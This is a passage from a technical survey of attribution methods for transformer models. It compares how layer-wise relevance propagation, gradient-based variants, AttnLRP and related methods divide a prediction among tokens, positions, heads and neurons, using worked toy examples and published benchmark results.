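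Rᵢ = xᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ dⱼ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ,

which is the proportional rule.

On a real transformer, the gradient also reflects how the attention weights, slopes and divisors would change with the input. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out where this breaks conservation, and the worst case is LayerNorm. They leave out its learned scale and shift but include a small constant c that the code adds to the variance to avoid division by zero. They prove that

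relevance before LayerNorm = c / (c + variance) × relevance after LayerNorm

With a variance of 1 and a typical c of 10⁻⁶, only about a millionth of the relevance remains. Achtibat and colleagues describe this as a 99% loss, but their own numbers give 99.9999%.

Gradient × Input scores sum to almost zero across LayerNorm because LayerNorm removes scale. Doubling every entry of a vector also doubles its standard deviation, so the output stays almost the same. The derivative in the direction of the input vector is therefore almost zero, and this derivative equals the sum of the scores. Individual entries can still get large scores, but the positive and negative ones cancel. If we write LayerNorm near the actual input as a linear part plus a constant, nearly the whole output ends up in the constant, which acts as a bias and isn't attributed to any input.

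The vector (1.5, 1.25), which LayerNorm turns into (1, −1), is an extreme case. With only two dimensions, small changes to the input don't change the output, so Gradient × Input gives both entries a score of zero. Freezing the standard deviation brings back the scores of 6 and −5 for the first entry of the output, which correctly add up to that entry's value of 1.

Achtibat and colleagues give another justification for the frozen divisor. They show that the same rule follows from a linear approximation of the normalisation at zero instead of at the actual input.

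Smooth activation functions cause a smaller problem that ReLU avoids. With GELU in the example's neuron, plain gradients would use the tangent's slope of 1.08 instead of the output-to-input ratio of 0.84, so relevance would grow by 29% on the way back. At a pre-activation of −1, GELU gives −0.16 but the gradient times the input is +0.08, so the relevance changes sign.

### Turning Gradient × Input into LRP

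Ali and colleagues found that changing a few lines of the model's code fixes Gradient × Input. PyTorch's detach() function makes the software treat a number as a constant when it computes gradients, and they apply it to the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor. The model's predictions stay the same, but the gradient becomes that of the frozen version.

Arras and colleagues describe the same trick for activation functions. They replace g(s) with

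s × [g(s)/s],

where the brackets mark the detached part. The value is still g(s), but the gradient is now g(s)/s, the slope that the identity rule requires. They prove for each LRP rule in common use on transformers that Gradient × Input on the modified model gives the same scores as applying the rule explicitly. Because this version never divides relevance by zⱼ, it also needs no ε for the linear layers. The division inside the brackets fails only if the pre-activation is exactly zero, and one can then set the output to a constant zero.

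To see how much freezing helps, Ali and colleagues started with a text made up entirely of unknown-word markers, put the original tokens back in order of relevance, and recorded the average probability of the correct class. A higher average means the method found the useful tokens earlier.

| Version | SST-2 | IMDb | Emotion in tweets | Hate speech in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 | 0.640 |
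| Gradient × Input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 0.772 |
| Attention weights frozen | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.797 |
| LayerNorm divisor frozen | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 0.829 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 0.838 |

Freezing the LayerNorm divisor accounts for most of the improvement on all four datasets, which fits the calculation of how much relevance LayerNorm loses. Freezing only the attention weights helps less, and on IMDb it makes the results slightly worse.

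Ali and colleagues also compared the sum of the scores with the model's output. With both parts frozen, the sum was close to the output, and the remaining differences probably come from biases. With plain Gradient × Input on a model that classifies handwritten digits, the sum tended to fall as the output rose, so those scores can't be read as shares of the output.

### When a block cancels part of the stream

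The proportional split at a residual addition can produce large scores when the two terms nearly cancel. Suppose one entry of the stream is 1.0 and a block adds −0.9, leaving 0.1. If the relevance of the result is also 0.1, the block gets −0.9 and the residual path gets +1.0. Conservation holds, but the scores are nine and ten times as large in magnitude as the relevance they came from. They grow again if the 1.0 is itself left over from a cancellation in an earlier layer. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) reports numerical instability from this cause. Measurements by Csordás and colleagues on Llama 3.1 suggest that such cancellation is common.

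These large scores aren't necessarily wrong. If everything after the addition stays frozen, removing the block's output really would raise the logit by 0.9. But a map full of large, opposing scores is hard to read, and a small error in the frozen approximation can matter a lot when the final score is the difference between two large numbers. Several alternatives keep the scores smaller:

| Rule for dividing a relevance of 0.1 | Block (−0.9) | Residual path (1.0) |
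|---|---|---|
| Proportional | −0.900 | 1.000 |
| Proportional, with ε = 0.1 | −0.450 | 0.500 |
| Equal halves | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Ratio of absolute values | 0.047 | 0.053 |
| Positive terms only | 0 | 0.100 |

With ε = 0.1, the stabiliser absorbs half of the relevance. The last three rules conserve relevance and keep both scores between 0 and 0.1, but they no longer show that the block opposed the result. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* keeps the proportional rule and then rescales the two branches' scores, which preserves their sum and limits the total for each branch.

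Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) proposed the ratio rule in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*. ResNet is an image classifier that also has residual connections. They tested the rule on ImageNet photographs by adding pixels to a blank image in order of relevance, then deleting them from the full image in the same order. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. The ratio rule scored 0.545, splitting relevance into equal halves scored 0.517, and sending no relevance through the plain residual connections scored 0.510.

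A difference of 0.028 is small for this test. In a separate comparison, rounding the finished map to a few levels raised the score by 0.134, and that step has nothing to do with residual connections. Otsuki and colleagues did not include the proportional rule in their comparison of splits, and they left transformers for future work. The ratio rule also applies to two branches the same absolute-value split that Bach and colleagues gave as an example of a poor explanation. In the case above, the rule gives the block positive credit even though the result would have been ten times as large without the block.

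Otsuki and colleagues write that earlier applications of LRP to transformers ignored residual connections. Ali and colleagues give no separate rule for them, but their method doesn't need one, because the gradient of a sum passes unchanged to both branches, and multiplying it by each branch's value gives the proportional split. The usual transformer implementations therefore keep the signs of the scores but can produce large, opposing ones. This seems tolerable in language models, where Achtibat and colleagues saw no visible noise in the attributions.

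### Noise in vision transformers and the gamma rule

Achtibat and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gives noisy maps for vision transformers. They attribute the noise to gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradients vary almost at random between similar inputs. They suspect that text models are less affected because their inputs are discrete tokens, but they did not test this explanation.

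Their remedy is the gamma rule, an existing LRP rule that gives extra weight to the terms that agree with the total. If zᵢⱼ is the term xᵢwᵢⱼ and the output zⱼ is positive, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γ Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ⁺ is zᵢⱼ if that is positive and zero otherwise. For a negative output, the rule boosts the negative terms instead. With γ = 0, this is the proportional rule. As γ grows, the opposing terms count for less and less, until only the agreeing terms get any relevance.

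In the two-token example, the only opposing term is the −1.5 that enters the neuron, so γ matters only there.

| γ | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.50 | 6.25 |
| 0.05 | −1.17 | 5.92 |
| 0.25 | −0.35 | 5.10 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 4.11 |
| No limit | 1.50 | 3.25 |

The scores add up to 4.75 in every row, but token 1's score becomes positive once γ exceeds 0.4. Zeroing token 1 has an effect of −1.5, and zeroing token 2 has an effect of 3.25. The first row agrees with the effect for token 1 and the last row agrees with the effect for token 2, but no value of γ gives scores that agree with both.

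The gamma rule makes a big difference on vision transformers. The figures below are Achtibat and colleagues' faithfulness scores on ImageNet for LRP with frozen attention weights, measured as the area between the two perturbation curves.

| Model | Epsilon rule | Gamma rule |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 2.53 | 6.06 |
| ViT-L-16 | 4.96 | 6.97 |
| ViT-L-32 | 4.07 | 5.99 |

The gamma rule has a parameter to tune, however. Achtibat and colleagues tried several rules on each type of layer and kept the combination that did best in perturbation tests. They chose γ = 0.25 for the convolutional layer that reads the image patches, γ = 0.05 for the linear layers outside attention, and the epsilon rule for the linear layers inside it. They also report results on perturbation tests, so some of the gain may come from this tuning. It's reassuring that the same settings did best for all three models, but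 they warn that other models may need different values.

*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) deals with uneven gradients more directly by rescaling each layer's gradient to the same overall size. It then computes relevance in the last layer from the absolute values of the gradients and activations, so those starting scores can't show evidence against a prediction.

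### From translation models to complete transformers

Researchers first used LRP on transformers to study machine translation. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) scored the relevance of attention heads in the encoder, which reads the source sentence. In each layer, a few heads scored much higher than the rest. Many of these attended to a neighbouring word or to a grammatically related one, such as a verb's subject.

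The heads with high relevance usually put most of their attention on a single token. The exception, which attention weights alone would not have identified, was the most relevant head in the first layer. It spread its attention more widely and tended to favour the rarest words in the sentence.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues then trained the model to switch off unnecessary heads. In an English–Russian model, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score, which measures translation quality from 0 to 100, by only 0.15. The positional and grammatical heads were removed last. This supports the LRP ranking independently, because the pruning did not use the LRP scores.

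In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) used conservation to measure how much a translation model relies on the source sentence, and how much on the words it has already produced, when it chooses each word. Relevance scores add up to a fixed total, so they give the percentage that comes from the source, which a simple ranking can't. They trained English–French models on 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs and found that models with more training data relied more on the source and concentrated their relevance on fewer tokens. When they replaced the words already produced with a random sentence, the source's share dropped sharply, even if the model had seen only one random word. This fits earlier reports that translation models sometimes ignore the source and produce fluent but unrelated text.

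These percentages depend on the choice of rule. Voita, Sennrich and Titov counted only positive terms, including at residual additions, so no token could get a negative score. They also tried weighting positive and negative terms equally, but rejected this because the patterns in the maps looked unreasonable. That judgement was about plausibility, so it doesn't show whether the percentages are faithful. Comparing models with the same rule is safer than relying on any single percentage.

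Arras and colleagues exclude this version and the one in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* from their tests because neither conserves relevance inside the attention block without an added normalisation step. The version by Ali and colleagues fixed that problem, but according to Arras and colleagues, its code had no LRP rule for the MLP block's activation function. The missing rule makes no difference with ReLU, but causes the errors described earlier with GELU. As far as Arras and colleagues know, Eberle and others published the first LRP implementation for a complete transformer in 2023.

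The gated neurons in current language models also need a rule for dividing relevance between the two factors they multiply. The approach of Ali and colleagues suggests freezing the activated gate and sending all the relevance through the other factor. Achtibat and colleagues instead give half the relevance to each factor, which divides a plain product among the tokens the same way integrated gradients does.

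Achtibat and colleagues measured the effect of this change on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, keeping all other rules the same. The faithfulness score rose from 2.09 to 2.50 on IMDb reviews and from 9.49 to 10.93 on next-word prediction for Wikipedia articles. Both gains are several times larger than the reported uncertainty, so the choice of which factor receives the relevance matters in gated models.

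## How should relevance be divided between attention weights and token values?

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by an attention weight, which also depends on the tokens through the queries and keys. If the product raises the logit, the credit could be split between the value and the queries and keys that made the weight large. One option is to freeze the weights, which gives all the credit to the values.

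In the two-token example, the head's output has a relevance of −0.25, the sum of −1.5 from token 1's product and 1.25 from token 2's. The proportional rule can assign these two shares to the values by treating the weights as constants, or to the weights by treating the values as constants. Doing both would assign a total of −0.5, twice the output's relevance. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* proves that this doubling happens in any matrix product, so a rule that conserves relevance has to assign all of it to one factor or divide it between the two.

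### Attention maps weighted by gradients

One family of methods keeps rollout's chain of matrices but makes each matrix depend on the class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, give the simpler version. For each attention weight in A, they compute the gradient G of the chosen class's score, which measures how much the score would change with that weight. They multiply the two, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

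Ā = mean over heads of (G ⊙ A)⁺

The map M starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it to M + ĀM, which equals (I + Ā)M. The final map is therefore a product of matrices, as in rollout, and the identity in each factor again represents the residual connection.

In the example, the gradients are −2 for token 1's weight and 5 for token 2's. Multiplying them by the weights gives −1.5 and 1.25. After setting the negative product to zero and adding the identity, the scores are 0 and 2.25. Without the neuron, the gradients would be 2 and 1 and the scores 1.5 and 1.25, so token 1 would rank first. Rollout gives the same map in both cases. The gradient therefore reflects the effect of the MLP blocks, because it passes through every block between the attention weight and the output.

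The residual path, by contrast, always has an entry of 1 in the matrix, whatever later blocks do with the vector it carries. In the example, token 2's residual path carries a relevance of 5, mostly because of the neuron, but its entry is still 1. The balance between the two paths also depends on the scale of the output. Doubling all the logits leaves the model's top choice unchanged but doubles the gradients, so attention counts for more relative to the residual path.

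*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* presents an earlier, more elaborate version, which replaces A in the formula with the LRP relevance of each attention weight. It computes these relevances with a full LRP pass from the class score through the MLP blocks, residual connections and attention blocks. The relevance of a weight in a low layer therefore reflects how much relevance passed through each block above it and how much bypassed the block through the residual connection. However, the method still combines the layers with the same fixed identity.

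This LRP pass keeps only the positive terms in linear layers. In the example, it starts from a relevance of 1 and assigns relevances of 0.16 and 0.07 to the two attention weights. Multiplying these by the gradients gives −0.32 and 0.34, so the final scores are 0 and 1.34, the same ranking as before.

The method's rescaling at residual additions can make a block that worked against the prediction count as support for it. If the two branches' relevances sum to T₁ and T₂ respectively under the proportional rule, the rescaling gives the first branch a fraction |T₁|/(|T₁| + |T₂|) of the total relevance being divided. So if a branch's sum has the opposite sign to that total, the rescaling reverses the sign of every entry in the branch.

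The method uses the same rescaling for the product of attention weights and values. Before rescaling, each factor gets the full relevance, so the two totals are always equal and rescaling leaves each factor with exactly half. AttnLRP later derived this equal split from general principles.

Both methods produce different maps for different classes, which rollout can't do. In one film review, BERT's tokenizer had split "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the relevance-weighted map counted the two fragments as evidence for opposite classes. The improvement over rollout comes only partly from the gradient. The paper masked the pixels of ImageNet photographs from most to least relevant and averaged the model's accuracy along the way, so a lower score is better. The full method scored 17.0%, compared with 18.2% when attention weights replaced the gradients, 18.0% when only the last layer was used,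 and 20.1% for rollout.

The drawback is that neither map can show evidence against a class. For the example's second class, with the readout vector (−1, 1), the gradients are −6 and 5. The simpler method then gives scores of 0 and 2.25, the same as for the first class, even though token 1 counts three times as strongly against the second class as against the first.

Achtibat and colleagues also object to the relevance-weighted version. A weight's relevance is already roughly the weight times its gradient, so multiplying by the gradient again gives something like a squared relevance. A weight that lowers the score could then come out positive, because its relevance and gradient are both negative. Token 1 avoids this in the example only because the LRP pass dropped the negative term at the neuron and so gave token 1's weight a positive relevance.

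### Measuring the residual term in these maps

Later methods replace the fixed identity with a measured share. Huang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, rescale each row of Ā to add up to 1 and update the map to

aM + bĀM, where a + b = 1.

To find the residual share a, the method multiplies each entry of the vectors entering the attention block by its gradient, does the same for the attention output, and keeps only the positive products. The share is the first product divided by the sum of the two, averaged over all positions and entries. If attention adds nothing useful, its products are zero and the residual path gets all the relevance. Rescaling the rows also stops the map from changing when the logits double.

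A single average per layer is still crude because it would give every position the same split, and in BERT the share that comes from other tokens varies widely between positions.

GradSkip, the method in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026), applies a similar idea while passing relevance backward. If O is a layer's output, O′ the previous layer's output and g the gradient at O, the share that follows the attention matrix is

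Σ|g ⊙ O| / (Σ|g ⊙ O| + Σ|g ⊙ O′|),

and the rest stays at the same position. The paper says that layers which mostly copy their input will contribute little to the explanation. That doesn't follow from the formula if O is the layer's full output, as its definition suggests. A layer that copies its input perfectly has O = O′, so the share is one half, the same fixed split as rollout's. The formula would work as intended if O were only what the layer adds.

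GradSkip also changes how the heads are combined, giving more weight to those whose attention falls on positions with large gradients and to those whose attention is concentrated on a few tokens. In a test that inserts and deletes pixels, an equal mix of the two criteria scored 0.45, compared with 0.35 for gradients alone and 0.33 for concentration alone. The researchers tuned this mix on ImageNet's validation set, which also supplied the test images. They ran no such comparison for the residual share, so its effect is unclear.

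### The case for freezing the weights

The methods above stay close to attention maps and do not divide the logit exactly. Ali and colleagues conserve relevance by treating the attention weights as constants, so the queries and keys get no relevance. Later papers call this approach CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

Their main argument is a calculation of what goes wrong otherwise. Plain Gradient × Input follows the values, the queries and the keys at once, and the relevance it gives them adds up to

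relevance of the output + 2 × Σⱼ Covⱼ(score, vector) · gⱼ

Here gⱼ is the gradient at output position j, and Covⱼ is the covariance between the tokens' scores before the softmax and their vectors, with the attention weights as probabilities. The extra term is zero only if the high-scoring tokens don't differ from the others in a way that affects the output. That would be unusual, since the scores are meant to pick out particular tokens.

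In the two-token example, suppose the attention scores are ln 3 (about 1.1) for token 1 and 0 for token 2, which gives the weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The extra term is then −2.88. An attention block with a relevance of −0.25 would pass back −3.13, and the tokens' relevance scores would add up to 1.87 instead of the logit's 4.75.

Freezing the weights removes the extra term, so the scores add up to 4.75 again. Ali and colleagues also had a precedent in the LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply a signal much as attention weights multiply values. Earlier researchers had treated those gates as constants and got better explanations than from Gradient × Input.

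Another advantage is that relevance never passes through the softmax, which can add noise. Achtibat and colleagues argue for sending relevance through the softmax in language models, but they recommend skipping it in vision transformers when speed matters. Their softmax rule is slower in vision transformers and improved faithfulness only slightly, from 6.06 to 6.19 on one model.

### A word that only directs attention

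Freezing the attention weights hides tokens that matter because they affect where attention goes. Suppose one head at the last position produces the answer to this invented prompt: "Ana has a red hat and Ben has a blue hat. The colour of Ben's hat is". The head's query comes from the second "Ben" and matches a colour whose vector picked up the same owner's name in an earlier layer. The head puts a weight of 0.9 on "blue" and 0.1 on "red". At full weight, the value at "blue" would add 4 to the logit of "blue" and the value at "red" would add nothing, so the head contributes 3.6.

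With the weights frozen, all 3.6 goes to the position of "blue", and the second "Ben" gets zero from this head. But changing that name to "Ana" swaps the weights and reduces the contribution to 0.4. The name is responsible for a difference of 3.2, yet a map with frozen weights would suggest that the model produced its answer without using the question.

In a real model, the omission is usually less complete, because earlier layers can copy a name from one position to another through their values. Achtibat and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x7B, a language model, an encyclopedia passage and asked in what country Normandy is located. With frozen attention weights, "Normandy" got the most relevance for the answer "France", so the place name did not disappear from the map. AttnLRP gave the most relevance to "France" in the passage. The two methods also treat Mixtral's gated neurons and routing layers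 differently, so the attention rule may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Half for each factor

Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to include the queries and keys without counting anything twice. For the product of an attention weight and a token value, they use Shapley values, averaging each factor's contribution over the two orders in which the factors could be added.

If the attention weight α and the token value v both start at zero, setting α to its actual value first leaves their product at zero. Setting v then raises the product to αv, so v gets all the credit. In the opposite order, α gets all the credit. Averaging over both orders gives each factor αv/2. By the same argument, each of N multiplied factors gets 1/N of the product.

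An attention output is a sum of such products, so AttnLRP first divides its relevance among the products with the proportional rule and then halves each share. If Oⱼₚ is entry p of the output at position j and Rⱼₚ is its relevance, the attention weight from position j to token i gets

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ Rⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ)

The values get the same expression, summed over j instead of p. In the two-token example, the two values receive −0.75 and 0.625, as do the two weights, which gives the correct total of −0.25.

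The best argument for giving each factor half the relevance is symmetry. A product is zero if either factor is zero, so multiplication alone gives no reason to favour one over the other. But attention weights, unlike values, always add up to 1 at each position, so one weight can't fall to zero without others rising. The calculation above ignores this. A baseline of equal attention to every token might be more natural for the weights, and would lead to a different division.

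### Through the softmax to the queries and keys

The half of the relevance assigned to the weights then passes through the softmax, which turns scores x₁ to x_N into weights s₁ to s_N. AttnLRP replaces the softmax with its linear approximation at the actual scores. Raising score xᵢ changes its own weight sᵢ at a rate of sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) and every other weight sⱼ at a rate of −sᵢsⱼ. The score therefore contributes xᵢsᵢ(1 − sᵢ) to its own weight and −xᵢsᵢsⱼ to each of the others.

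The proportional rule divides each contribution by the weight it goes into and multiplies by that weight's relevance Rⱼ. From its own weight, score i gets xᵢ(1 − sᵢ)Rᵢ, and from each other weight it gets −xᵢsᵢRⱼ. Adding these up gives the softmax rule:

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

where the sum now includes j = i. A score gets relevance to the extent that its weight has more than a fair share of the total.

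The tangent also has a constant term, which for weight j is sⱼ(1 − xⱼ + x̄), where x̄ is the attention-weighted average score. AttnLRP treats this term as a bias, which absorbs relevance Rⱼ(1 − xⱼ + x̄) that never reaches any token. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax still outputs weights of 1/N when all its scores are zero. Something other than the scores produces those weights, so it seems reasonable for the bias to keep some relevance.

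In the two-token example, the weights' relevances of −0.75 and 0.625 add up to −0.125. Token 1's score gets 1.10 × (−0.75 + 0.75 × 0.125), or −0.72. Token 2's score is zero, so it gets zero relevance. The remaining 0.60 goes to the constant part. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so the half rule applies again, and the key of token 1 and the query at position 2, which comes from token 2, get −0.36 each.

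| Path | Token 1 | Token 2 | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | −0.75 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Key and query | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Constant part of the softmax | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Residual connection | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Total | −1.11 | 5.26 | 0.60 |

The negative score for the query makes sense, because the query directs attention to token 1, which lowers the logit. Rules that treat the attention weights as constants can't capture this effect.

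We can compare these totals with what happens when we set each token's vector to zero and let the attention weights adjust. Without token 1, the two weights become equal and the logit rises to 7.5, so token 1's effect is −2.75. Without token 2, the logit falls to 1, so token 2's effect is 3.75. AttnLRP's 5.26 for token 2 is closer to 3.75 than the 6.25 from frozen weights, but its −1.11 for token 1 is further from −2.75 than the −1.5 from frozen weights. AttnLRP halves the value's relevance, and for token 1 the relevance returned through the key doesn't make up for the loss.

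The rule also depends on the absolute size of the scores, even though the softmax output depends only on the differences between them. Adding 1 to both scores in the example would leave the attention weights the same but change the scores' relevances from −0.72 and 0 to −1.38 and 0.66.

Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance among the scores causes worse problems. Some earlier versions of LRP passed each weight's relevance directly to its score, or spread the constant part evenly over the scores. Either method can assign relevance to a score of zero, such as token 2's, and the result explodes when the next step divides by that score. Achtibat and colleagues tried both on Llama 2 with a passage about Mount Everest. Relevances that lay between −4 and 4 under AttnLRP grew to around 10¹⁵, and the maps looked like random noise.

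AttnLRP gives the second "Ben" in the hat example only a little credit. Suppose the scores before the softmax are ln 9 for "blue" and 0 for "red". Half of the 3.6 goes to the value at "blue". The softmax rule passes back only 0.40 of the other 1.8, and the constant part absorbs the remaining 1.4. The query and the key split the 0.40 equally, so "Ben" gets 0.20, although changing the name would lower the logit by 3.2.

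The problem gets worse when the head concentrates more of its attention on one token. With a weight of 0.99 on "blue", the name's relevance score falls to 0.05, while the effect of changing the name rises to 3.92. The softmax is almost flat there, so small changes to the attention scores hardly affect the weights. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this and note that relevance can still flow through the values. That keeps the map from being blank, but it doesn't restore relevance to the word that determined which value the head selected.

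Still, the small amount of relevance that passes through the attention weights seems useful. When Achtibat and colleagues replaced only the frozen weights with AttnLRP's attention rules, the faithfulness score for Llama 2 rose from 1.72 to 2.09 on film reviews and from 7.85 to 9.49 on Wikipedia articles.

### Relevance for positions

The attention weights depend on word order as well as on the words. Attention alone can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so transformers also encode each token's position. Some add a position vector to each token's embedding. Llama and many other recent models instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier LRP methods lose the relevance that belongs to these positional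 encodings, and propose rules to recover it.

When the model adds a position vector P to an embedding E, the rule is the usual proportional one, applied to each entry:

R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) × R(P + E)

A map that reports only the token embeddings' share of relevance will not add up to the output, because it omits the share assigned to positions. Bakish and colleagues measured the positional share in three sizes of DeiT, an image classifier, and found that it was 16.8% of the total relevance in the tiny model, 22.4% in the small model and 9.2% in the base model.

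Whether this breaks conservation in practice depends on where the backward pass stops. Ali and colleagues score the vector P + E as a whole, so their scores already include the position's share. Maps that continue back to the pixels of an image, as AttnLRP's do for vision transformers, lose that share because the position vector doesn't come from any pixel.

When a model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, there is no separate position vector to score. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as another factor in a product and apply the half rule, so in every layer the position gets half the relevance of its rotated query and half the relevance of its rotated key. A token's final score is the positive relevance of its embedding plus the positive relevance of its position, summed over all layers.

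To show why this matters, they construct a tiny attention block in which the queries and keys are zero, every value is the same constant, and only the distance between positions affects the attention scores. Standard LRP gives every token in this block a relevance of zero. But the construction leaves out the softmax, which would make the weights add up to 1 and the output the same constant whatever the positions were. A better example is a head that always attends to the previous token. Its weights depend entirely on position, so a method that tracks only token content can't account for them.

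The measured gains are moderate. On film reviews with Llama 2, Bakish and colleagues added tokens back in order of relevance, and the average score rose from 0.779 with AttnLRP to 0.796 with their method. In the companion test, which measures the squared change in the logits, the error fell by 14.5%. For a smaller Llama model, they report that their full method reduced this error by 39%, while a version that uses only positional relevance reduced it by 51%. On next-word prediction with Llama 3, the average score rose only from 0.559 to 0.562.

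Positional relevance alone often did about as well as AttnLRP, which Bakish and colleagues take as evidence that position carries an important signal. In the Llama models, however, the relevance they assign to a rotation is a fixed fraction of the relevance of the query and key it acts on, and queries and keys also depend on the words. The "position only" map for these models may therefore mostly measure how much each position's queries and keys mattered in every layer.

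How the relevance scores are added up also matters. When Bakish and colleagues removed the separate positive-only sum for each layer, the average score on film reviews fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. They did not report AttnLRP with a similar positive-only sum, so part of the gain over AttnLRP may come from dropping negative relevance. Dropping it also means that the final relevance scores no longer add up to the logit.

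The GradSkip paper separately tested both methods on two vision transformers and two image datasets. In all 12 comparisons, which involved inserting and deleting pixels, the method with positional relevance beat AttnLRP by 0.02 to 0.04 on scores of around 0.3.

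## Can these methods show which heads, MLP blocks and neurons carried the contribution?

Token scores don't show which parts of the model used those tokens. A researcher who wants to correct a wrong answer, or check whether two answers rely on the same mechanism, also needs scores for the heads, MLP blocks and neurons.

Attention weights can't supply these scores. MLP blocks and neurons have no attention weights, and the weights can't rank the heads because every head's weights add up to 1 at each position, whether the head adds a long vector to the residual stream or almost nothing.

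### Direct logit attribution

We already split the two-token example's logit among its three components by taking the dot product of each component's output with the readout vector. This is called direct logit attribution.

Direct contributions leave out what later blocks do with a component's output. In this example, the head's output feeds into the neuron, whose pre-activation of 1 is the sum of 2 from token 2's embedding and −1 from the head. Dividing the neuron's contribution of 2 in these proportions assigns 4 to the embedding and −2 to the head.

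| Component | Direct contribution | After tracing the neuron's inputs | Fall in the logit on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 2's embedding, residual path | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Attention head | 1.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Neuron | 2 | passed on | 2 |

The head's direct contribution supports the prediction, but removing the head raises the logit by 0.25 because the neuron's contribution grows from 2 to 4. The traced score gives the correct effect for the head but is too high for the embedding, because removing the embedding switches the neuron off.

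*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) defines this kind of compensation as the change in the logit minus the change in the component's own direct contribution. For the example's head, that is 0.25 − (−1.75), or 2. The paper finds that self-repair occurs in language models on ordinary text but is incomplete and noisy. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes one possible source in GPT-2 XL. When the model completes a sentence with a name from earlier in the text, some heads retrieve the name and raise its logit, and later heads attend back to the predicted name and lower its logit. Removing the retrieval heads should therefore weaken the suppression too.

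Traced scores from different layers overlap. The neuron's 2 is already included in the traced scores of 5 and −0.25, so adding it again would count it twice. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranked neurons in the language model Pythia-1B with and without passing credit through later MLP blocks. Leaving out those paths gives neurons that act through them scores that are too low, while including them can credit two neurons for the same effect. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024.

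### ALTI-Logit

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, a method that starts from direct contributions and traces the attention part back to the input tokens. It takes the dot product of each position's part of an attention output with the readout vector, then divides the result among the input tokens using the shares that ALTI computes for the layers below.

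In one of the paper's illustrations, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit for "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it contributes 5 + 1 = 6. The method can also compute these contributions for each head and explain the difference between two logits. For example, the contributions showed that GPT-2 Small relied on the subject, "report", when predicting "has" or "have".

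ALTI-Logit gives each MLP block a score but, as Arras and colleagues point out, doesn't trace that score any further back. In the two-token example, it gives 1.5 to token 1, 1.25 to token 2 and 2 to the MLP block, for a total of 4.75. Token 1 appears to help the prediction because its negative effect on the neuron is counted in the MLP block's score instead of its own. Arras and colleagues also note that ALTI-Logit stops at the level of tokens and heads, while LRP scores every neuron.

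### Information Flow Routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, look for the connections that mattered most to a prediction. They treat the model as a graph in which each node is the vector at one position after one block, and each edge is a vector that an attention head, an MLP block or the residual connection adds to that node. An edge's importance is its ALTI score, which measures how close its vector is to the sum of all the vectors added at the node. The algorithm starts at the final vector, keeps the edges whose importance exceeds a threshold, moves to the nodes those edges come from and repeats.

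In the two-token example, the final vector gets 58% of its importance from the residual path around the MLP block and 42% from the block. One step lower, token 1's vector gets 55%, token 2's residual path 36% and token 2's vector through attention 9%. These shares are never negative and don't depend on the target token. The second class, with readout vector (−1, 1), would have the same shares even though the head's direct contribution to that class is −1.25.

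The MLP block's input is a single node, so the method doesn't show which token in that node the neurons responded to. The method also treats each MLP block as one edge while splitting attention into many. Ferrando and Voita note that this is partly why MLP blocks generally look more important than heads.

They compared their routes with circuits, which are small sets of components that together perform a task. Researchers had found these circuits by activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt and measures the change in the prediction. One circuit in GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary".

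The routes contained most of the heads from this circuit, along with several heads that were active on every prompt. Those general heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, attention and MLP blocks were more active in the lower layers, but the last MLP block was also highly important. Some heads were active mainly on code or on text in particular languages.

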